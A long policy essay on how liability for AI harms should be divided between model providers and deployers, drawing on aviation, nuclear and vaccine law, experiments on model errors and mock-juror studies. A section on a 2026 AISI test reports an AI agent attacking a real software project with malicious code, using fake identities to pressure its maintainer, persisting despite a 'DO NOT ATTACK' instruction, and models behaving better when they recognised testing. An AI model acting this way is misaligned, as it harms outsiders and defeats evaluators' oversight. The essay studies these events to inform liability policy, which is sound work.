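Helland and Tabarrok's study of private planes provides the best evidence on how users behave when they can no longer pass losses on to the manufacturer. The major American manufacturers, Cessna, Beech and Piper, had been building small planes since the 1920s and 1930s. Thousands of very old ones were still flying, and plaintiffs could sue over any of them. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

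The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against the manufacturer of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. For components, the 18 years run from installation. Most of the fleet was already that old in 1994, so the Act barred most claims over those planes immediately.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate manufacturers' precautions from those of owners and pilots. When liability moves from a manufacturer to its customers, both usually change their behaviour, and the accident rate shows only the combined effect. But the manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane made its main safety decisions when it designed and built the plane. If accidents became less common just as manufacturers' liability ended, owners and pilots must have been taking more care.

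The working paper follows a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003. The annual probability of an accident was about 0.74 percent, and losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced that probability by about 11 percent, which implies about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary of the published version, puts the reduction at 13.6 percent.

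Helland and Tabarrok tested this in several ways. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed nearly the same drop as those that lost their cover on the day the law took effect. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no drop, so the result was not just an effect of turning 18. A comparison of only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15 percent, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance.

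Owners and pilots seem to have responded mostly by changing how they flew. They retired more old planes and flew much less at night, when flying is more dangerous. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The evidence that they flew fewer hours overall is weak. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, attributes more than two thirds of accidents to pilot error, so pilots can do a lot to prevent them.

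The result supports the main argument for deployer liability, that users take less care when somebody else will pay. It matches De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that a doctor will check an AI system's advice less often if the developer is liable. But a careless pilot may die in a crash, whereas a software company's owner loses nothing when a patient has an allergic reaction unless the law or the market makes the company pay. Deployers may therefore respond less than pilots to a change in liability, especially if they have few assets.

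The study cannot show whether lifting liability makes manufacturers less careful, because it covers only planes whose design was already fixed. This matters for AI models because providers can keep improving them after release, and an exemption modelled on the aircraft law could take away a reason to do so. A limit based on a product's age would also have little effect in a market where leadership lasts only months.

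GAO reports that manufacturers' shipments fell from 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000. GAO's experts considered the Act the most important cause of the recovery, but they also credited a strong economy and schemes that let companies buy a share of a plane. The size of the Act's contribution is uncertain because there was no unaffected American industry to compare with.

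The average price of a new piston-engine plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, a 25 percent increase after inflation. One likely reason prices did not fall is that the Act mainly removed claims over planes that manufacturers had already sold. A company owed those damages whether or not it built another plane, so removing them helped it stay in business but hardly changed the cost of the next plane, which still came with 18 years of liability. Similarly, a law that ended AI providers' liability for their old models might keep them in business without making access cheaper for deployers.

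Some families presumably lost compensation for deaths caused by old manufacturing defects. Helland and Tabarrok think these families were unlikely to recover the money from anyone else, since distributors could generally use the same defence. The study does not estimate how much the families lost.

### Nuclear power: one firm pays, and all contribute

The Price-Anderson Act instead requires a nuclear plant's owner to assume all liability for damage to the public, even if a supplier's mistake caused the accident. Congress wanted private companies to build and run reactors, but electric utilities and reactor suppliers feared the cost of a catastrophic accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore do not need to find out whether the owner or the supplier was at fault.

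This resembles deployer liability, but it comes with compulsory cover. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the two layers:

- The plant must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If damages exceed that sum, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total.

A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more. Reactor owners pay the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

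The Price-Anderson scheme has paid small claims reliably. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US nuclear regulator, counts claims over 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, with total payments and expenses of about $522 million. The largest share, about $71 million, came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living costs and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. However, $29 million of the $71 million went on expenses, and litigation continued until 2003.

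No accident has drawn on the second layer, so its performance in a disaster is unknown. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, about twelve times the American liability limit for one incident.

The Act's effect on safety is even harder to establish. It has covered the industry since its early years, so there are no uncovered American plants to compare, and federal inspectors also regulate every reactor. Critics plausibly argue that it weakens operators' incentives to prevent accidents. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that pooling operators' risks gives none of them a reason to consider the dangers of its own site. An operator with capped liability also ignores any harm above the cap.

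But liability was not the operator's main financial worry. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for claims and litigation. An LSE (2014) article finds that when electricity prices were deregulated, American plants produced more power without becoming less safe. It suggests this is because a plant that sells at market prices loses profit whenever a safety problem shuts it down. Deployers have a similar private incentive only if customers notice their errors and leave.

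The effect on supply is also uncertain. The nuclear industry regards the Price-Anderson liability limit as essential for building new reactors, while opponents consider it an unjustified subsidy, and both could be right. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that investors choose technologies well only when they face the full consequences of their decisions. If the cap makes reactors artificially cheap, more construction is not in itself evidence that the law works.

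The nuclear scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. There are fewer than a hundred large reactors, each with a federal licence, and their owners can afford the premiums. A company with thirty employees could not buy $500 million of cover, and a regulator would struggle to collect a levy from thousands of deployers, many of which might close before an accident. The scheme also places the cost of a supplier's mistake on its customers. If a design flaw led to accidents at three reactors, every reactor's owner could owe up to about $498 million, while the firm that designed them would owe the victims nothing. A few models underlie most AI products, so the same rule would shield the firms best able to remove a shared flaw.

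### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines are the closest example of a concentrated market that suppliers leave altogether. After lawsuits over alleged injuries drove some manufacturers out of the childhood vaccine business, Congress passed the 1986 Act to keep the rest. The Act limits manufacturers' liability and pays injured people through a no-fault programme, so they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose funds the payments, so the cost falls on everyone who buys vaccines.

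Galasso and Luo report that Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines and found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold. One of the policies was the 1986 Act, and the other two raised demand directly. The combined estimate therefore shows that vaccine makers respond to better prospects, but not how much of the response came from the liability shield. Because it measures only trials, it also does not show whether existing vaccines became safer or whether injured children received more than they would have won in court.

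A similar fund for AI would spare the patient from proving whether the model or the software company's instructions caused the missing allergy. The fund would still have to establish that an AI error injured her, which may be harder for a bad summary than for a known reaction to a vaccine. The vaccine programme also relies on the FDA to review each product before sale, so liability is not the main protection against unsafe vaccines. Without a comparable review of models, the fund would need to charge riskier providers and deployers more, because a flat tax on every token would charge careful and careless providers at the same rate.

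## Tests of which firm can prevent which failures

Unlike a no-fault fund, a court that wants to assign the loss to the cheapest cost avoider, or to a careless firm, has to find out whose care would have prevented the injury. Computer scientists have run experiments that help with this, though most were designed for other purposes.

### Tracing a fault back to its source

Anyone who took the broken wheel off MacPherson's Buick could see the bad wood, but examining a model that a deployer has fine-tuned may not show which firm caused a fault. Several combinations of the provider's original model and the extra training could produce the same behaviour. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI components to ingredients in a blended soup.

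Their first case study is a hiring tool whose developer must explain why the tool rejected an applicant. The tool uses other firms' models to process résumés and reference letters. A common way to explain a model's decision is to make hundreds or thousands of small changes to the input and see which ones affect the result. Doing this to other firms' models would be expensive, so each firm explains its own model and the last firm combines the explanations.

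Every explanation contains some error, and Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. For example, if each extra model doubles the existing error and adds one unit, an error of 1 for a single model becomes 3 for a chain of two, 7 for three and 15 for four.

They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations with explanations computed from access to the full chain. The two differed more as the chains grew longer or wider. To reverse a decision, an applicant following the combined explanation would have had to change more about the application than one following the full-chain explanation.

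These networks were tiny, and the method doesn't apply directly to a model that writes summaries. The clinic case also has a short chain, so exponential growth matters less there than access to the model. The software company can rerun a faulty record many times at its own expense, but only the provider can look inside the model. The provider has little commercial reason to help small customers look inside the model if they can't easily switch to another provider.

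The second case study tests how much a provider's choices limit the deployer. Hopkins and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. They counted a classifier as fair if the background did not affect its results. They trained base models under fairness constraints of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned them under further constraints, producing more than 10,000 models.

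Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but the base model still limited what the fine-tuned model could achieve. The stronger the fairness constraint on the base model, the more accuracy the developer fine-tuning it had to give up for a given level of fairness. The type of constraint on the base model also mattered more than the type used in fine-tuning. A customer's changes can therefore undo a provider's safeguards, but they can't always fix problems in the base model.

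There is some evidence that language models behave similarly. Hopkins and colleagues cite Hu and co-authors (2025), who found that further training on harmless material can bring back knowledge a developer had deliberately removed from a language model. This supports the warning by Williams and colleagues that a deployer can weaken safety features without meaning to. The finding does not show how often routine fine-tuning, such as on good clinical summaries, has that effect. A deployer that fine-tunes a model should probably repeat the provider's safety tests afterwards, which it can do only if the provider has published them.

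### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A provider may be unable to pay if all its customers' products fail at once, so it matters how often failures coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of 14,042 exam questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

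Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them. Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on a shared supplier.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants with the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each of 20 firms used a model picked at random, about 20 percent still got none. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have gotten none. Some applicants who got no interview were presumably poor candidates, so not all of the 20 percent were rejected in error.

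Copies of one model tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents that use the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters among N agents is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

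Using several providers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But forecasting probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an event surprises everybody. The two studies also used different questions and measures, so they don't show that models from rival companies are more alike than copies of one model.

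*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general version of this objection. Suppose half the questions are easy, so that each of two models gets 90 percent of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 10 percent right. Each model is then right half the time overall. If their results were independent given only that overall accuracy, both would be right or both wrong on 50 percent of questions. They are actually both right or both wrong on 82 percent, although neither model has influenced the other.

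When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from how often the models failed, so a question that all the models failed because of a shared weakness would be counted as hard. For the leading commercial models, they could not tell whether shared weaknesses or hard questions explained the agreement.

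Simultaneous failures do patients and insurers the same harm whatever causes them, but the cause matters for deciding who could have prevented it. If one provider's model omits an allergy that its rivals' models keep, that provider could probably have done better. If every leading model omits it, switching providers would not have helped the software company, and no provider looks careless compared with the others. A screen showing the original allergy entry may then be the only affordable precaution. Adding providers to the market would also spread the risk less than one would expect from their number.

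Exam questions and forecasts are very different from patient records. Two deployers using the same model will also give it different instructions and data, so their products should fail together less often than identical copies would. These studies don't measure how much less often.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running AI agents on a simulated computer network, where each had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

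In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI controlled what a deployer usually controls, although it was not selling a product. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full ability. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Anthropic had trained the model, which did these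 things without being told to deceive people.

AISI's researchers then tested how much each side's choices mattered by replaying the worst run in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited this summary and let the model continue. They made up to 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

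Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. With about four edits, when they asked it directly, it answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence that a deployer's instructions matter, but that a deployer can't rely on them alone. The prohibition might have worked better in the original instructions, where a deployer would normally put it.

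Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the results give some evidence about the providers' role.

| Model | Provider | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
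| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Model versions from the same provider differed as much as models from different providers. This suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour, but the newer Anthropic models also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so its figure is hard to interpret too.

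The models also differed in why they stopped. Opus 5 and the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles that a deployer can put up, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack where there are fewer obstacles.

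The researchers kept the hacking filters off throughout and did not compare runs with and without outside access, so they did not measure how much filters or blocking access would help. It is safe to infer that blocking access would help, since an agent with no connection can't reach an outsider. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

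### Sorting the failures

The table groups failures by the firm best placed to prevent them. "Measured" means an experiment varied the precaution or the model, and "inferred" means the grouping is based on reasoning from other evidence.

| Failure | Best placed to prevent it | Basis | Records a court would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's model drops allergies that rival models keep | Provider | Inferred; exam results show that models differ, but not what a fix costs | The provider's tests of that version; rival models' output on the same records |
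| All leading models drop the same allergies | Deployer, with a screen showing the original entry | Inferred; shared errors are measured only on other tasks | Rival models' output; the deployer's tests and screen design |
| A 150-word limit squeezes out the allergy | Deployer | Inferred | The standing instructions in force that day |
| Fine-tuning weakens a safeguard | Both | Measured for image classifiers; mostly inferred for language models | The model before and after fine-tuning; the training data; test results for both versions |
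| An agent attacks an outsider | Both | Measured for the choice of model and for explicit instructions; inferred for access and filters | The full transcript; access and filter settings; the model version |
| A deployer can't explain a decision accurately | Provider, by giving access | Measured in small simulated networks | Both firms' explanations and the means to rerun the models |

Some failures come from combining parts that each work as designed. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines, and another company's software classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot replies based on that classification, and the employer receives a formal report. Neumann and Singh argue that an audit of the model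 alone would miss this failure, while an audit of the finished chatbot would catch the result but not explain it.

One firm may be able to prevent a failure that has two causes. Suppose a tester runs the summariser on 1,000 records that contain an allergy. The summaries omit the allergy in 2 cases with neither a model fault nor a word limit, 20 with only the model fault, 15 with only the word limit, and 90 with both. When both are present, fixing the model would prevent 75 omissions and lifting the limit would prevent 70, but doing both would prevent only 88, so a court can't add up what each firm could have prevented. Once one firm has acted, the other's fix prevents only 13 or 18 more omissions, which may not justify its cost. The cheaper fix might then be enough, and the cheapest cost avoider would be the right firm to hold liable.

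### What a court could reconstruct

To produce those four figures after an accident, someone would need the record, the software company's instructions and the exact version of the model. The software company holds the instructions, but the provider decides how long an old version stays available. Replays also measure only how often the model fails, so a court can't be certain what caused a particular injury. If the model omits the allergy in 4 percent of reruns with the word limit and 1 percent without it, the limit probably caused this patient's injury.

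Järviniemi and colleagues had unusually good access, including the model's unsummarised written reasoning and an agreement with Anthropic that let a few researchers on each side read unredacted transcripts. But they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but call their evidence for this indirect. A patient who wanted to prove negligence would need the training records.

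The model's written reasoning is also unreliable. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of its answers cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. A provider could quote this reasoning in court to argue that the tester's set-up had misled its model. The replays, in which the attack continued despite the evidence, are a better guide.

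Providers can search for failures across many customers and tests, but they may miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, in a set the search had missed, only while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A deployer with thirty employees could not have run that search, and neither could an injured patient's lawyer without a court order for the provider's logs.

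## Experiments on how jurors divide fault

Even with complete logs, a court that applies proportionate liability needs percentages of fault, and in an American trial the jury usually sets them. Small differences in these percentages affect how much the victim collects. In the clinic example, when the software company has only $20,000, lowering the provider's share of fault from 30 percent to 20 would cut what the patient collects from $50,000 to $40,000.

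### Blaming the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors. Each judged two of four written cases, giving 398 sets of answers. The researchers first taught them that an act counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

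In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company behind it. The company had developed and deployed the AI itself, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a provider and a separate deployer.

The jurors divided the fault three times. In the first phase, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the AI company or the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last phase, they learned the rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive as the jurors entered their numbers.

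Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did so mostly in the two cases where the AI company had contributed to the harm.

| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced passages for other users | 39.6% |
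| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted another business's records without asking | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A scammer used a cloned voice, but nobody could show that the AI had made that recording | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and fasted on a friend's advice | 9.5% |

Jurors who credited everyday AI systems with plans or feelings were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

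### Where the blame went

Three jurors in the manuscript case each initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 to the AI company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's 15 percent differently.

| Juror | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C raised the shares of the victim and the user and cut the company's.

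Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user. If the company ought to absorb the whole share, as Juror A thought, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. It went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up in proportion is acceptable, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (The calculation leaves out two answers that had blamed the AI for everything.)

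The higher figure is the right one if a company should be liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court added the two shares together. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the company, because Juror B only did what many American courts do with the share of a defendant who cannot pay.

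Every juror in the experiment first had the chance to blame the AI, but a real verdict form would not list it, so neither figure shows what would happen in a real trial. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault among three parties from the start, so it is hard to know whether the victim would have fared any better.

### Ranking fault and measuring it

The jurors were better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. For each party, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether it had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, a party with more yes answers than another received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent expected by chance. When two parties had the same answers, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37 percent of comparisons,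 compared with 27 percent expected by chance.

Some of these differences may be sensible, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that one party was far more careless than another. But proportionate liability depends on each party's share of the fault, as well as on who was more at fault. In the clinic case, a ten-point difference shifts $10,000 of liability, and jurors who agree on every fact may still differ by more than ten points.

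### Telling jurors what their percentages will cost

Under some legal rules, compensation jumps when a percentage crosses a threshold. Jurors who know the threshold might adjust their findings to get the result they want. In the last phase, about two thirds of the jurors learned one such rule, while the others learned only rules without a jump. The table gives the estimated increase in answers on the side of the threshold that favours the victim.

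| Rule | Threshold | Increase, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A company with 1% of the fault can owe all the damages | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability for majority fault | The same, but from 51% | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with 1% of the fault gets nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | A victim with 50% or more gets nothing | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |

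None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, and together they came to 3.9 points (0.3 to 7.6). Among jurors who had learned a rule with a jump, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among the other jurors.

The few who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the AI company's fault from 10 to 51 percent, exactly the threshold, assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though no such promise appeared in the case. Another cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and gave nearly the same explanation as before.

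The experiment may understate how often real jurors would do this. It reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to stay consistent, and it did not have them deliberate with other jurors. Best and Donohue (2012), as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in places where doing so would bar compensation. That comparison can't prove the rule caused the difference, but it came from actual juries.

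### Does this support joint and several liability?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause one indivisible injury. They argue that blame often shifts from the AI to a user who has less money than the AI company, so the victim may never collect that share of the damages. They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make the company pay.

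The evidence for the second argument is fairly good. In the two cases that tested ordinary joint and several liability, the AI company had done nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who learned the rule had first assigned the company no fault in 58 answers, and after learning it they changed only two of these, both to 10 percent. They were not told whether the user could pay, though the practice questions had shown what happens when a user has no money. Jurors who knew that the victim would otherwise go unpaid might have been more tempted to assign the company some fault.

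Blame leakage is a weaker reason for the proposal, because the remedy is much larger than the problem. If the editor in Juror B's answer had no money, joint and several liability would raise the AI company's bill from $47,000 to $88,000. Only $6,000 of the extra $41,000 reflects blame that moved from the AI to the editor, and the rest is the editor's own share. The rule would not return the $2,000 that the victim lost when his own share rose. As the paper acknowledges, it also would not correct the shift in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim.

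Instructing jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's would address leakage more directly. If Juror B had followed that instruction, the company would have owed $55,000 and the victim's share would have stayed at 10 percent. Nobody in the experiment received such an instruction, so its effect is unknown. The stronger argument for joint and several liability is the economic one about judgment-proof deployers, which does not depend on how jurors treat machines.

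### Two firms in front of a jury

Nguyen and colleagues leave out the split between developer and deployer because both are probably corporations that can settle it by contract. That is reasonable for two large companies but less convincing when a provider with market power offers a thirty-person company the same terms as everyone else. A contract between the firms also cannot replace the jury's percentages for the patient, because under proportionate liability those percentages limit what she can collect from each firm.

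According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lima and co-authors (2023) found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more. But the users in such studies are not usually businesses that have built a product.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. When the user had asked only for quick money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's average blame rating was 74 and the user's was 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's average was 47 and the user's was 87.

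Another experiment added the developer, who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer about equally responsible in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user's responsibility but hardly changed their ratings of the AI's. If jurors treat companies the same way, a deployer would have good reason to bring its provider into court, and the deployer's share of the fault might depend partly on who else is in the case.

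Carro and Lagnado also split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, which is roughly how a provider's model and a deployer's software fit together. When the user had asked only for money, the average blame ratings were 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and 28 for the user. The tool was nearest the harm and received somewhat more blame than the model, which would count against deployers. But the participants were judging machines, and the story did not assign the two parts to different companies.

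In medicine, people must also decide how much to blame the doctor. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) reports that 66 percent of the American public and 57 percent of physicians would hold the physician responsible for an error in care that involved AI, while 33 percent of the public and 44 percent of physicians would hold the vendor responsible. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American evidence suggests jurors more often hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. Jurors might therefore have some sympathy for the doctor who trusted the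 summary, which would leave more of the fault for the two companies. But a summary is not a treatment recommendation, and jurors may expect a doctor to check for allergies.

### Do people take the care that theory predicts?

Economists have also tested liability rules in experiments where people can lose real money. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), German students earned money by doing sums. In each round, a student acting as a firm could pay 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. If an accident happened, another student lost all of their 30 or 50 units. Someone who cared only about money would never pay without liability, and would always pay under strict liability or negligence.

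The students paid 50 percent of the time with no liability, 66 percent under strict liability and 70 percent under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was not significant. Liability increased care, but much less than predicted. The increase came mainly from students who described themselves as selfish, so companies that put profit first may respond more than the averages suggest.

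Firms did not take less care when the victim's loss was more than they could pay. But they could still cover at least 70 percent of the loss, so the precaution was worth its cost. A firm that could pay only a fifth of the 50-unit loss, like the software company, would have spent 1 unit on the precaution to save 0.4.

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) found that people behaved differently under negligence and strict liability. According to Angelova and colleagues, participants under negligence kept steadily to a well-chosen standard of care for 35 rounds, while those under strict liability took too much care at first and too little at the end. No other participant lost money in an accident, which may have affected how participants behaved. A later experiment, *Laws and Norms*, found that liability made people more considerate of strangers, and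 suggests that strict liability did so more than negligence. These experiments give no clear reason to prefer either rule.

In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) tested the situation closest to that of a provider and a deployer, in which two firms jointly cause one harm. They paired 240 students in Strasbourg for 20 rounds. Each student played a firm and chose a level of care from 0 to 23, and the ideal was about 13 for both. Each firm owed half the damages, and some pairs were also jointly and severally liable. The table shows average care, with the theoretical prediction in brackets. Welfare is the firms' total wealth and profit minus the harm.

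| Firms' assets | Rule | Richer firm's care | Poorer firm's care | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 15.9 (19.6) | 3.1 (0) | 104 | 162 |
| 120 and 20 | Each pays only its half | 15.5 (16.1) | 0.9 (0) | 108 | 171 |
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 13.1 (10.7) | 9.0 (10.7) | 62 | 248 |
| 120 and 55 | Each pays only its half | 12.6 (10.7) | 7.8 (10.7) | 78 | 236 |
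| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 2.1 (0) | 0.6 (0) | 423 | −149 |
| 80 and 20 | Each pays only its half | 3.4 (0) | 1.4 (0) | 394 | −123 |

As theory predicts, firms that could not pay took far too little care. When only one firm could pay, it took about the same care under both rules, although theory predicted much more care under joint and several liability. Welfare was slightly higher when each firm paid only its half. When both firms could pay, joint and several liability did better, even though the rules should have been equivalent. Garcia and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should use joint and several liability in industries where firms are well capitalised, and separate shares where insolvency is likely.

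That advice doesn't consider how much victims recover. When the firms had assets of 120 and 20, average harm under joint and several liability was 104, and together they could pay all of it. When each firm owed only half, average harm was 108, and victims would have received about 74. This suggests that, with a rich provider and a poor deployer, joint and several liability would do more to compensate patients than to make the provider careful. But the experiment fixed each firm's share at half. Under proportionate liability, a provider that expected a jury to assign it 10 percent of the fault would have much less reason to take care than the richer firm did in the experiment.

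## Contracts and insurance between providers and deployers

A contract can change which firm pays, whatever percentages of fault a jury assigns. A deployer that signs up for API access usually accepts the provider's standard business terms, which divide many losses between the two firms.

### What the standard terms provide

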